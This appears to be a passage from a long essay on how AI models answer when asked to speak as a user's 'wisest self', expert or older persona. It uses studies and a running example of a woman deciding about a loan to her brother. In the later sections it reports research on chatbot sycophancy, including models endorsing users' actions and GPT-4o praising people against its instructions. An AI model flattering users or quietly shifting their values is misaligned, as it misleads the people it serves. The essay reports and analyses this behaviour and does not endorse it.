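Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, while the experts' ratings favoured that party for about 20% and only 15% had voted for it. Die Linke, on the far left, got under 2% of the recommendations, compared with 5% by the experts' ratings. A model that simply favoured the left would have made the opposite mistakes. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training text, or that Gemini may rate the centre-right parties as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. They didn't ask Gemini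 to choose a party without a voter description, so its default choice can't be compared with its errors.

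## Stereotypes of wisdom, age and expertise

Ana lent her brother a week's pay in March. He hasn't paid it back, and now he wants to borrow more. She asks a model what the wisest version of her would do. The model answers that this Ana would pause quietly, try to see her brother's point of view, admit that she has made mistakes too, and remember that in ten years the money will matter less than whether they still talk.

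That may be good advice, but a model could give it to almost anyone with a brother. If it does, it is using the same *stereotype of wisdom* for each person, meaning the model's learned picture of how wise people sound and what they conclude.

The stereotype of wisdom combines a calm, balanced and humble manner with conclusions that favor moderation, forgiveness and taking the long view. A model can produce either without the other. "Forgive him and stop counting" is a stereotypically wise conclusion with none of the manner, while a reply in that manner could conclude that Ana should refuse the loan and ask for the March money back. Ana would act on the conclusion, and the manner may only affect how much she trusts it.

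### Wise reasoning

Psychologists who study wisdom pay more attention to how people think than to how they sound. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve. Calculation can fail because the values at stake can't be measured on one scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because the decision will change what the person wants.

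Some of these strategies produce an answer, and many of those are rules of thumb, such as "put family first". But such rules can conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost", so a wise person also needs ways to choose between them and to notice when one has stopped working. Johnson and colleagues call this *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking. It includes recognizing what one doesn't know, asking for other people's perspectives, and noticing how a situation differs from similar ones.

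In one of their examples, Willa's children are arguing bitterly about money. She tells them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later, which is close to what the model told Ana. But Willa would question her usual advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. A model that has learned only the stereotype would give the same advice without checking for that.

Igor Grossmann, one of the paper's authors, has developed a way to measure this kind of thinking. An earlier draft by Johnson and colleagues lists the four elements of his model of wise reasoning: intellectual humility, seeking out other people's viewpoints, integrating them, and recognizing uncertainty and change. The Financial Gazette describes one of his studies, in which participants read letters to the advice column Dear Abby and newspaper articles about international conflicts, then talked through how each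 situation might unfold and why. People with higher scores tended to report happier relationships, less depressive rumination and greater life satisfaction, and the scores predicted well-being better than IQ alone.

Two people could both score highly on such a test even if one would lend the brother more money and the other would refuse. But most psychological theories of wisdom also include concern for others and for the common good, so someone who reasoned carefully towards a purely selfish end wouldn't count as wise.

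People may also reason more wisely about other people's problems than their own. Psychologists call this Solomon's paradox, after the king who was famous for his sound advice but made foolish decisions about his own life. The meta-analysis *Do bystanders always see more than the players?* describes the first experiment on it, in which participants recalled either their own conflict or someone else's and then completed a scale of wise reasoning. Those who recalled someone else's conflict scored higher. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* found this gap more clearly among American participants than Chinese ones, but the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

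A wiser Ana may therefore be the present Ana on a day when another driver describes the same trouble with his brother, and she tells him without hesitation not to lend any more. She needn't be older or speak more gently. Ana could include what she would tell that driver in her prompt, so that the model has some of her own judgement to work from.

### Who seems wise

A model learns about wisdom from what people have written, so whom people regard as wise matters. Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, asked participants in 16 samples to compare ten people facing a difficult choice with no clear answer. The ten included a scientist, a teacher, a doctor, a 12-year-old, a 75-year-old and the participant. For each pair, participants judged which person would be more likely to do things such as "think logically" or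 "care for others' feelings", covering 19 characteristics. They also rated how wise each person was.

Two broad dimensions explained the comparisons reasonably well in all eight cultural regions. Rudnev and colleagues call one *reflective orientation*, which covers thinking before acting, using logic, controlling emotions and drawing on past experience. The other, *socio-emotional awareness*, covers caring about people's feelings, paying attention to their perspectives and recognizing that one might be wrong.

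Ratings of wisdom correlated more strongly with reflective orientation (0.47) than with socio-emotional awareness (0.23). When two people seemed equally reflective, participants usually rated the more caring one as slightly less wise. For example, they rated the scientist as wiser than the teacher, although they thought the two were about equally reflective and the teacher was more caring. Care and humility raised the rating a little only for highly reflective people. The 75-year-old scored high on both reflective orientation and socio-emotional awareness.

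So humility and warmth aren't enough to make someone seem wise. People picture a wise person as a level-headed, experienced thinker who is also kind. Participants rated themselves as more socio-emotionally aware than most of the others, but less reflective. If people want a wiser self to have what they think they lack, they want better thinking from it more than a softer tone.

The samples weren't representative of their countries, and the study measured who seems wise, which may differ from who reasons well. But a model trained on human writing is likely to absorb people's impressions of who is wise, whether or not it learns anything about who reasons well.

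### How a model could learn the manner without the reasoning

Text about wise people contains many outward signs of wisdom, such as measured sentences and advice to let things go, but probably much less of the thinking behind them. A novelist may give an old woman's verdict without her reasons, and someone who spent three weeks deciding whether to forgive a brother may write down only the decision. A model that learns to predict such text gets more practice at producing the manner and the conclusions than the reasoning that leads to those conclusions. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that such a model can become a "popularity parrot", which repeats common associations because they are common.

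Training on people's ratings could then reinforce this wise-sounding manner. A rater can see immediately that an answer is calm and considers both sides, but can't tell whether it suits Ana's brother. Johnson and colleagues note that training usually scores a model's output and not its reasoning, so an answer may score well for the wrong reasons. They expect a system trained this way to copy many of a wise person's decisions without being wise about its own thinking. *Architectural Wisdom* also warns that a chain of thought can be "reasoning-shaped text" that didn't produce the answer.

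These are arguments and not experiments, but *The Assistant Axis* (2026) illustrates how a model can sound profound while saying little. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B to push it away from its usual assistant persona, then asked it questions about itself. It tended to take on a mystical persona, and one answer began, "In the grand tapestry of reality, I find myself at the nexus of duality". Someone asking for help with a family loan would easily see that an answer like this was no use, but a better imitation of wisdom would be harder to spot.

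Johnson and colleagues also suggest ways to train the reasoning. Developers could first teach a model to recognize when a situation calls for humility and then teach it to act humbly, or they could reward it only when both its strategy and its answer are right. The paper also considers the possibility that no amount of training would be enough, because language models don't explicitly plan ahead. This looks too pessimistic now that models work through long proofs, which requires planning and abandoning approaches that fail. A harder problem is that, before training a model to reason wisely, people would have to agree on when Ana should be humble and when she should be firm.

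### Older and expert personas

Early results suggested that telling a model to be an expert made its answers more knowledgeable. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) began each question with "If you were a", followed by a persona. They had Vicuna-13B, a small open model, play thousands of games in which it chose between two slot machines ten times and tried to learn which paid better. It earned more as the persona's age rose from 2 to 20. On multiple-choice exams, it did best as an expert in the exam's subject, and better as an expert in a related subject than as an expert in an unrelated one.

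The effect of age was largest when the model had to describe things. Salewski and colleagues asked ChatGPT to play people of different ages and describe types of car, then had an image-recognition system match the descriptions to photographs. The system was correct about 4% of the time when ChatGPT played a 2-year-old and 54.9% of the time when it played a 20-year-old.

This shows that a model can perform below its ability when it imitates a toddler, but not that older personas are wiser, because the slot-machine results didn't improve significantly between the ages of 20 and 60. The advantage of expert personas may have a similar explanation, since the ordinary personas used for comparison included an "average student", and a model may give an average student's answers when asked to be one.

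Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, used better comparisons. They gave seven models 162 personas, covering traits such as occupation, religion, education and political views. They also asked the same questions with no persona and with 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant". The paraphrases all describe the same role, so differences between their results show how much a model's answers vary with wording alone.

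Accuracy varied more across the 162 personas than across the paraphrases in every model and on every set of questions. On questions about popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by 38.56 percentage points between its best persona, an asexual person, and its worst, a person with a fascist ideology. GPT-4's best and worst personas were only 4.58 points apart, averaged over the question sets.

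Expert personas helped only on narrow topics, and not reliably. On psychology questions, the psychologist persona ranked first and the prompt without a persona ranked third. The psychologist fell to 20th on social science as a whole and to 56th on the full 57-subject exam, where the prompt without a persona ranked first. Health-expert personas did worse than no persona even on health questions.

In later work, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) also found in *Prompting Science Report 4* that instructions such as "You are a world-class physics expert" didn't reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, while personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a young child, often reduced it. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that when language models first appeared, people had assumed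 personas would help a lot, but that "it matters less today".

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, separated expert manner from expert knowledge. On the same 57-subject exam, accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. But on open-ended requests marked by another model, expert personas raised the scores for writing, role-play, science and extracting information from text. Hu and colleagues explain that the science persona gave answers a more structured format, which the marking model scored higher, without adding facts.

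The two effects can have opposite results within one subject. Mistral 7B correctly calculated that the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice is 35 in 36, but when told to be a maths expert, it counted nine rolls that total less than 3, although there is only one. Most of the models were small. Unlike the others, the two that had learned from a larger model's reasoning did better on reasoning, coding and science with almost any persona, so the choice of expert hardly mattered.

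A "wise" persona might likewise improve the tone and organization of an answer without improving the judgement. These experiments also suggest another reason an answer might shift. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that exam scores rose with the persona's education, from high school to college to graduate level, although the model had the same knowledge each time. When a current-self prompt describes Ana as a van driver, the model may follow a stereotype of what van drivers don't know. Adding that she is wise or well informed may improve the answer only by removing that stereotype.

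Stereotypes of age don't always match those of wisdom. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gave models personas and asked them to judge moral dilemmas in which a narrator may have done something wrong. Personas aged 60 tended to blame the narrator more, contrary to the stereotype of the forgiving elder. This may be realistic, since the paper cites psychological research in which older people judged even accidental harm more harshly because they weighed the outcome more and the intention less. Ana might therefore get a sterner answer about her brother if she asks for herself at 60 rather than her wisest self.

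### How far personas move moral answers

The effect of any of these instructions depends on how readily a model's moral answers change with the persona, and two studies appear to disagree on this.

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *When Prompting Fails to Sway*, found that models' answers hardly change with the persona, a resistance they call *inertia*. They built personas from random facts such as age, sex, income, religion, occupation and country. Seven models answered two questionnaires as 200 of these people, rating each statement on a six-point scale. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and the other covers personal values. On average, about 60% of the personas chose the same option. When the researchers repeated the test with new sets of 200 personas, the models' average answers to the questions correlated at about 0.99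 between sets.

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, used the same moral questionnaire, and found that personas do change the answers. They gave 15 models 100 written personas and asked each question ten times per persona, for ratings from 0 to 5. They then calculated two quantities:

> *R* = 1 ÷ (average of *σ*)
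>
> *S* = average of *τ*

*σ* is the standard deviation of a model's ratings when it answers the same question repeatedly as the same persona. *R*, or moral robustness, is high when these repeated answers agree. For each question, *τ* is the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings, so *S*, or moral susceptibility, is high when different personas give different answers. *S* ranged from about 0.66 to 1.04 points, which is substantial on a scale from 0 to 5.

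The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. If 60% of personas rate a statement 4, 20% rate it 5 and 20% rate it 2, most personas give the same rating, which looks like inertia. But the standard deviation is 0.98, close to the top of the range that Costa and colleagues found.

The correlation of 0.99 is even less informative about individual personas, because it compares the averages of whole sets. If half the personas rated a statement 5 and half rated it 1, every large random set would average about 3. The sets would agree almost perfectly, even though changing the persona could move the answer by four points.

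The studies also used different personas and mostly different models. A list of demographic facts may reveal less about someone's morals than a written description does. Lee and colleagues' prompt also told the model that it was important to form its views independently, which may have weakened the persona. Some agreement would be expected among real people too. The statement on which the models agreed most was that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do.

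Costa and colleagues found that larger models within each series tended to be slightly more susceptible to personas, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.15).

Robustness varied much more than susceptibility. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *R* was about 108, so its repeated ratings typically differed by about a hundredth of a point. For DeepSeek V3 and the two Grok models, *R* was about 3.3, so their ratings typically differed by about a third of a point. Almost all of this variation depended on which company made the model, so Costa and colleagues attribute robustness to the later stages of training. Susceptibility didn't clearly depend on the company, and they suggest that it comes from the initial training on text. If they are right, models from different companies may have learned much the same stereotypes of wisdom, and Ana couldn't avoid them by asking several models.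 But the evidence for this is thin, because 15 models are too few to rule out differences between companies.

A high *S* shows that a model responds to the persona, but not that it responds correctly. A model that portrayed every priest as severe and every nurse as gentle would be highly susceptible but often wrong.

### No direct test

No one seems to have published a test of how a model's answers change when it has to speak as a user's "wiser self", "wisest version" or "ideal self". The nearest studies measure something else. For example, a later *Future You* experiment, published in 2025, again measured how chatbots that speak as a user's future self affect users. It assigned 92 people to talk for seven minutes with a future self by text, by voice or through an artificially aged talking portrait, or with a neutral voice chatbot. The paper also mentions a future-self chatbot for young people.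 Half of its users said that its replies sometimes felt formulaic in stressful situations. A stereotype of wisdom might feel like that, but many chatbots get the same complaint.

*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) is about the model's own ideal self rather than a person's. The researchers took 32 attributes from psychological questionnaires, formed all 496 possible pairs, and asked four models which attribute in each pair a future update should improve. Every model ranked the qualities of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant highest, followed closely by self-understanding, and ranked pride last. This ordering would be a poor guide to what Ana wants, because someone who keeps lending money because she can't say no might be better off with more pride.

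From this evidence, a "wisest self" prompt will very probably change the manner of an answer, since expert personas do so even when they reduce accuracy. It won't supply any facts. It will probably change few verdicts on cruelty or basic fairness, where models have strong defaults whatever the persona. Verdicts on loyalty and authority are more likely to change, and Ana's question about her brother is largely about loyalty. The direction of the change is harder to predict. Models tend to give answers that make a good impression, which favours forgiveness, but they judge more severely when told to answer as a 60-year-old.

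### What the stereotype may get right

A prediction that fits a stereotype of wisdom could still be accurate. People have been writing about family quarrels, and how they later felt about them, for thousands of years. If those who think carefully about such quarrels usually end up more forgiving, a model that has read their accounts should predict that Ana would too.

Johnson and colleagues provide some support for this, noting that much folk wisdom consists of rules of thumb that cultures have developed and passed on, and that simple rules often work well because they use only the most relevant information. A complicated method can treat accidental details as important, which statisticians call *overfitting*. This is a danger when a model has only a paragraph about someone. Given that Ana drives a van and has two children, it might invent an elaborate reason why she in particular would refuse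 to forgive her brother, when "people usually forgive their brothers" would have been the better forecast.

Some of the stereotype's conclusions also have practical reasons behind them. People who have to deal with each other repeatedly often serve their own interests best by taking the other person's interests seriously. Ana will see her brother most evenings for years, so generosity may serve her well. The agreement that Rudnev and colleagues found across cultures is weaker support. It makes the picture of a wise person less likely to be a peculiarity of English-language websites, but people everywhere could share a mistaken picture.

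The written record is also biased. People who forgave a brother and became close to him again may be more likely to write about it than people who forgave a brother and lost another week's pay. Following people as they become more reflective would give better evidence. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI can change people's intellectual humility. If researchers also recorded what these people decided about loans and quarrels before and after the conversations, they could see whether humility makes people more forgiving.

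Even an accurate stereotype describes only what usually happens. Suppose 70% of people in Ana's position would forgive the debt after long reflection. A model that always answers "forgive" would be right for that 70%, which is useful if it has no other information. But it would give the wrong answer to the other 30%, who may include the people whose brothers are taking advantage of them.

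## How to tell idealization from stereotype

Suppose Ana's model answers that the wisest version of her would forgive her brother. That answer may be based on what she cares about and what her brother has done, or on the model's stereotype of wisdom. Ana can't tell which from the answer alone, so she has to change parts of the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

| What to vary or compare | If the prompt idealizes the person | If it applies a stereotype |
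|---|---|---|
| The facts supplied | The answer changes when a fact that matters to the person changes | The answer stays the same |
| The person's aims | People who want different things get different answers | Everyone moves the same way, to much the same place |
| The question | The answer sometimes moves away from the model's default position | The answer moves towards the default or a wise-sounding conclusion |
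| What people think once informed | Predictions match individuals | Predictions may match the average but miss individuals |

These predictions can fail. People who share an aim can rightly change their answers in the same way when they learn a fact that bears on it. Everyone who wants the diamond, for example, will want box B once they know the diamond is there. Answers can also differ between people for a bad reason, because models have stereotypes of van drivers and Republicans as well as of the wise. In one test, *Before You Poll with LLMs* changed a persona's party and kept the other 12 facts the same. For personas with Democrats' demographics, the new label altered the effect of the briefing on hostility by 0.38 points, more than the whole change recorded in real people. Ana should therefore vary what the person wants and keep the job, age and party the same.

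### Changing the facts and the aims

To test her prompt about the road charge, Ana could write two sets of pages about an invented city. In one, the charge speeds up deliveries but sends diesel lorries past the schools. In the other, it cleans the air around the schools but slows the vans. She could then pair each set with two descriptions of herself that differ only in what she wants most. An idealizing prompt should give these answers:

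| | Faster vans, dirtier air | Slower vans, cleaner air |
|---|---|---|
| Wants most to finish on time | Support | Oppose |
| Wants most to protect her children's air | Oppose | Support |

A model that applies one stereotype of wisdom to everyone would give the same answer in all four cells. A model that goes along with the last document it read would give both Anas the same answer. A model that ignores the pages would give each Ana one answer regardless of the facts.

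If the model supports road charges by default, the two "oppose" cells are the most informative, because the facts there conflict with the default. The trustee experiment had almost no such cases. The city is invented, like the Garam nuclear plant, so that the model can't rely on what it knows about a real city.

Ana should also test the wise wording alone, by asking for a version of herself who is "calm, humble and takes the long view" without including the pages of facts. Suppose her support is 3 out of 10 with a current-self prompt, 4 with the pages alone, 7 with the wise wording alone and 7 with both. The wording would then account for nearly all of the shift. She should also include irrelevant pages, such as the ones about chess, in the comparison.

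Some changes in a model's answers are only noise. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-6-sol's personas the same questions again with no discussion in between, 16% of the answers changed, with a range of 5% to 30% across their six models. *Before You Poll with LLMs* reports that rerunning Gemini with more randomness in its choice of words changed the average shift from −1.36 to −1.55, but acknowledges that it did not measure how much the answers vary when nothing changes. Ana could run each version of her prompt 20 times, spread over four or five paraphrases, and disregard any difference between versions that is no bigger than the difference between paraphrases.

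### How much of the difference between people survives

With answers from several people, one number measures how much a prompt makes their answers alike. In this invented example, five people rate their support for a policy on a ten-point scale. A model then gives a rating as each person's ideal self, and afterward the five people study the policy and rate it again.

| Person | First answer | Prompted ideal self | Same person once informed |
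|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 5.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

A regression finds the straight line that best predicts the later answers from the first ones. Its slope is:

> slope = sum of [(first − average first) × (later − average later)] ÷ sum of (first − average first)²

The slope is 8.4 ÷ 29.2, or 0.29, for the prompted selves and 23.4 ÷ 29.2, or 0.80, for the informed people. It is the share of the initial difference between people that remains, so if two people start one point apart, their prompted selves end up about 0.29 points apart, while they end up about 0.80 points apart once informed.

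Other statistics would not show this. The first answers correlate at 0.93 with the prompted ones and at 0.95 with the informed ones, because both sets keep the people in nearly the same order. Both lines imply that people move towards the same point, about 7.4. The model predicts the right direction, but it moves people 71% of the way to that point, whereas learning moves them 20%. Its predictions differ from the informed answers by 1.4 points on average, compared with 0.8 for a forecast that nobody would change.

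A slope below 1 doesn't always mean that people have become more alike, because first answers are noisy. Someone whose settled view is 4 may tick 2 on a bad day and 4 the next time, and will seem to have moved two points towards the middle. If the noise is random, its effect is:

> observed slope = true slope × reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in first answers that reflects stable differences between people. If it is 0.80, the slope will be 0.80 even when people learn nothing and just answer again, so the five informed people may not have converged. In the control group of *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, scores before and after an unrelated conversation correlated at 0.90. Each score averaged six questions, and a single question would usually be noisier.

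Noise can't explain the gap between 0.29 and 0.80, because both slopes use the same first answers. Dividing 0.29 by a reliability of 0.80 to correct for noise raises it only to 0.36. The right comparison for a prompt is the slope of people who learned something. If the evidence is decisive, their slope may also be low, and a prompt that preserved every difference between people would be wrong.

Something other than the idealizing instruction may be making the answers alike. In a survey that asked for first and second choices among several options, Jang and colleagues found that two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people who shared those traits. These personas had no instruction to be wise. Anyone who calculates a slope for an idealizing prompt should therefore calculate one for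 a current-self prompt too, to see how much of the difference between people was already missing without the idealizing instruction.

### When the person disagrees

Most users can't collect informed answers from other people, but they can read the model's answer and decide whether they accept it. Yudkowsky gives a person's own verdict great weight between friends. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", Yudkowsky thinks a friend should treat that as final, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and evolved too strong a tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He also wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He allows exceptions, such as between parents and children.

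Yudkowsky doesn't apply the rule to everything that might help Fred. Suppose a genie explains why Fred's wish is dangerous, Fred orders it to stop talking back, and the genie then grants the wish. Yudkowsky doesn't call this helping, and he sees little moral difference between murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet. He concludes that "different precautions apply" to genies and humans.

A chatbot that predicts Ana's considered opinion is more like the friend. Its extrapolations are unreliable, and she loses little if it defers to her. A system that could carry out a disastrous request would need stronger precautions, but it could refuse it without claiming that she secretly agreed with the refusal.

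The person who decides under the friend's rule can still be mistaken. Fred might deny that he hates Steve and be wrong. His disagreement is the strongest evidence against a prediction at short distance, where a correct extrapolation is by definition one he would readily accept. If a conclusion would take years of education to appreciate, his rejecting it after one paragraph is very weak evidence that it is wrong.

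Ana can also use her reasons for disagreeing as a test. Perhaps she rejects "forgive him" because her brother has borrowed from their mother and not paid her back either. She can add that fact to the prompt and run it again. If the model still tells her to forgive him, in much the same words, the stereotype becomes the more likely explanation.

### When the person agrees

A person's agreement with a prediction is weaker evidence than their rejection of it, because people also accept wrong predictions that come with good arguments. Suppose Ana would accept 90% of correct predictions and 70% of incorrect ones, and that a given prediction is as likely to be right as wrong. Her acceptance raises the chance that it is right only from 50% to 56%, while her rejection lowers it to 25%.

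Those figures are invented, but experiments show how easily a chatbot can change people's minds. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the midpoint of the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below. On average, the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes were still there two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation.

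Noisy extreme ratings would drift towards the middle anyway, and the control ratings started too near the middle to show this. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. If they are right, a chatbot can lead the same person to judge one act more strictly and another more leniently, and the person's acceptance of either view doesn't show that they already held it in some deeper sense.

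People may also defend an opinion merely because someone attributes it to them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and explain their choices. The page secretly swapped the responses 200 times, showing people the one they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised the response they had rejected. According to Wu, people in earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes noticed between a third and a half of the swaps at the time, and some swaps changed how people intended to vote.

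Telling Ana "Your better-informed self supports the charge" also attributes an opinion to her. She knows it is a prediction, and she cares more about road charges than most people care about two chatbot responses, so she should be harder to fool. But she may still find herself giving reasons for that opinion.

Flattery causes a different problem, because a flattering model is likely to report that the user's ideal self shares the user's present opinion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that almost all the models it tested endorsed users' actions much more often than people did. Users also tend to like flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared chatbots with different manners on questions about popular misconceptions. When pressed in conversation, the objective chatbot was right 81.9% of the time and the most flattering one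 8.7%, but participants rated the objective one as less respectful and less satisfying. Knowing about the problem may not be enough to avoid it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, and found that warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

Ana can make her agreement more informative by asking for two answers in separate conversations, one in which her informed self supports the charge and explains why, and one in which that self opposes it. If she would have accepted either answer on its own, her acceptance of the model's first answer means little. She should also write down her own view before she reads either.

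### Talking it over with a model

*DeliberationBench* measures how conversations with models change real people's opinions, and compares the changes with those in deliberative polls. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models and then rated the proposals again. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls and covered 12 topics, including taxes, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. Three-quarters of participants were assigned to discuss their topic, for an average of ten minutes, and the rest chatted about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

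The proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it in these conversations. The association was statistically significant for the questions on American politics (*p* = 0.02) and on chatbots (*p* = 0.01), but there was no sign of it after the chats about travel. Models that are poor at predicting how people change may therefore still be fairly good for people to talk to. But the comparison uses the average change on each proposal, so it can't show whether any individual changed as they would have in a poll.

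The conversations also didn't bring people's opinions closer together. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31. After the conversations, the gap between the parties hardly changed and the standard deviation rose by about 0.1, though the rise was not clearly larger than in the control group (*p* = 0.07). A model that steered everyone to the same wise conclusion would have reduced the spread, but telling people what they wanted to hear could well have increased it. The researchers suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, though they didn't test for it.

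The six models had about the same influence, even though participants rated some as far more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others. How impressive Ana finds an answer is therefore a poor guide to how much it has changed her mind.

### Asking people what they value

A model can also question someone before it predicts anything, as the system in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) does. In the first study, 21 people watched a computer-controlled character pick apples in a small shared orchard and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The system asked each person to explain their judgement of a few varied scenes, then suggested which features they seemed to be using and which others they might consider. The person replied, and if the exchange changed their idea of respect, they could judge the scenes again.

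Next, the system looked for the scene it was least sure about. From the conversation so far, it estimated the probability that the person would call a scene respectful, *p*(1), or disrespectful, *p*(0), and calculated:

> *U* = 1 − |*p*(1) − *p*(0)|

A scene with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.90, and one with 0.95 and 0.05 has an uncertainty of 0.10. The system asked about the most uncertain scene, then used the whole conversation to predict the person's judgements of new scenes.

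The predictions were 68% accurate, compared with 59% for a version that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. Guessing would have scored 50%. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid hitting someone, and the dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. Both studies were small and used GPT-3.5, a very old model.

Blair and colleagues also trained conventional models on up to 30 labelled examples from each participant. For respect, a shared model trained on everyone's answers did no better than chance (48%), because people meant different things by the word. One person considered only whether the character stayed in its own part of the orchard, while three others each used seven features. For the car dilemmas, where people agreed more, the shared model reached 77% and easily beat the dialogue. So a shared model can predict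 well when people's values are similar, and Ana mainly needs a method that asks about her when they differ.

Several participants also revised their definition of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't considered. Participants labelled the test scenes after the dialogue, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from people adopting the system's ideas, which made their labels easier to predict. Blair and colleagues count this influence as a benefit of reflection, and it may be one, but their accuracy figures don't show how much of the gain came from learning participants' values and how much from changing them.

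### Predicting reflection and helping with it

A model can predict what Ana would think after reflecting, or it can help her reflect and leave the conclusion to her. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) takes the second approach with an assistant that asks people about their decisions and declines to give advice. With this approach, Ana forms an opinion she actually holds and can defend, and the model doesn't have to guess how she would weigh the facts. But reflecting takes her time, and the model's help may influence what she concludes.

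In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, 400 people talked with GPT-4.1. The model spent 12 minutes asking half of them about the limits of their knowledge, other people's views and changing one's mind. Their intellectual humility rose 0.19 points more than the control group's on a seven-point scale, and the difference was the same two weeks later. Of this group, 14.5% improved by more than noise would normally produce, compared with 4.5% of the control group. However, the questionnaire asked whether people agreed with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", which is close to what the model had just taught them, so they may have learned how a humble person would answer without becoming humbler.

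BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a larger trial in which 3,793 British and American adults worked through problems with no AI, with optional AI advice, with AI advice they were required to ask for, or with an AI that only prompted them to reflect. Direct advice reduced several common errors more than prompts to reflect did. For example, after an unlucky trip on the better of two routes to an airport, people without AI were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the worse route next time than people whose trip had gone well. With direct advice, the difference was 10 points. But direct advice also made one marketing trick, adding an inferior decoy option, more effective.

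The reflective AI did better on the trolley problem. It reduced the difference between people's judgements of switching a train to another track and pushing a man off a bridge, but only if they saw the switching case first. According to BIT, the AI led them to notice how similar the cases are. This is an improvement only if the two acts are morally alike. The benefits didn't carry over to two later problems that people answered without AI. All these comparisons are uncertain because only 65% of the reflective group finished, compared with 94% of those without AI.

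An AI that asks questions isn't always better than a form. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analysed a randomized trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking with GPT-4o or by writing answers to nearly the same questions. In the larger of the two studies, those who talked to GPT-4o ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. That may not be a bad result, since careful thought can reveal good reasons for doubt, but the programme was meant to help people commit to a path.

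The transcripts suggest that pressure to decide was a cause. The form asked for each decision once, while GPT-4o asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended with the most doubt. That pressure wasn't randomly assigned, though, so the people with the most doubts may have hesitated more and been pressed more as a result. GPT-4o also praised people in half of its turns and almost never challenged them, although its instructions told it not to flatter them and to challenge them gently. The praise showed no link to the results.

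Even a model that takes no side can influence what people care about. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed not to recommend anything or promote any values, and others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. Those who talked to a model then gave more weight to personal interests such as achievement, relative to their ties and duties to others. The shift was moderate (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), similar for all three models, and almost gone by the next task. People's opinions of the model didn't predict how much they shifted. If Ana talks to a model about leaving her family for the training course, she should wait a day before deciding.

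She can also use her own reflection to test the model's predictions. She writes down her view of a question, asks the model what she would think after an evening with four pages of evidence, and saves the answer without reading it. She then reads the pages without the model's help, writes down her new view and compares it with the prediction. One question won't reveal much, so she repeats the test with 20. If she changed her mind on six of them, predicting no change every time would have been right 14 times, so the model has to do better than that. She can also check whether its mistakes usually lean toward its default position, as they would if it were relying on a stereotype.
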